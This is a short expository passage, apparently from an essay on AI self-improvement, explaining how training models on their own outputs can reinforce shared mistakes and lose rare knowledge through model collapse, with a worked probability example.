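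Improvement through training can also get stuck. If a proof checker or the result of a game can expose a model's wrong answers, the next model can learn from only the right ones. Without an outside signal like these, training mostly reinforces what the model already does, as with Yudkowsky's imagined Go network. A vote among copies of the model doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake, and a new model trained on the winning answers will repeat that mistake almost every time.

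Rare knowledge can also disappear. Suppose a fact appears in 1 per cent of a model's texts, and each new model trains only on 100 texts written by the one before. The chance that none of the 100 contains the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, later models can't recover the fact from their predecessors. Larger samples preserve this fact but still lose rarer ones. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Training every model on the original human texts as well prevents the loss in this example, but it adds nothing the first model couldn't have learned. The experiments with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, hyperagents and AIDE² all kept their language models fixed, so they don't show how well a self-improving agent would avoid this problem.
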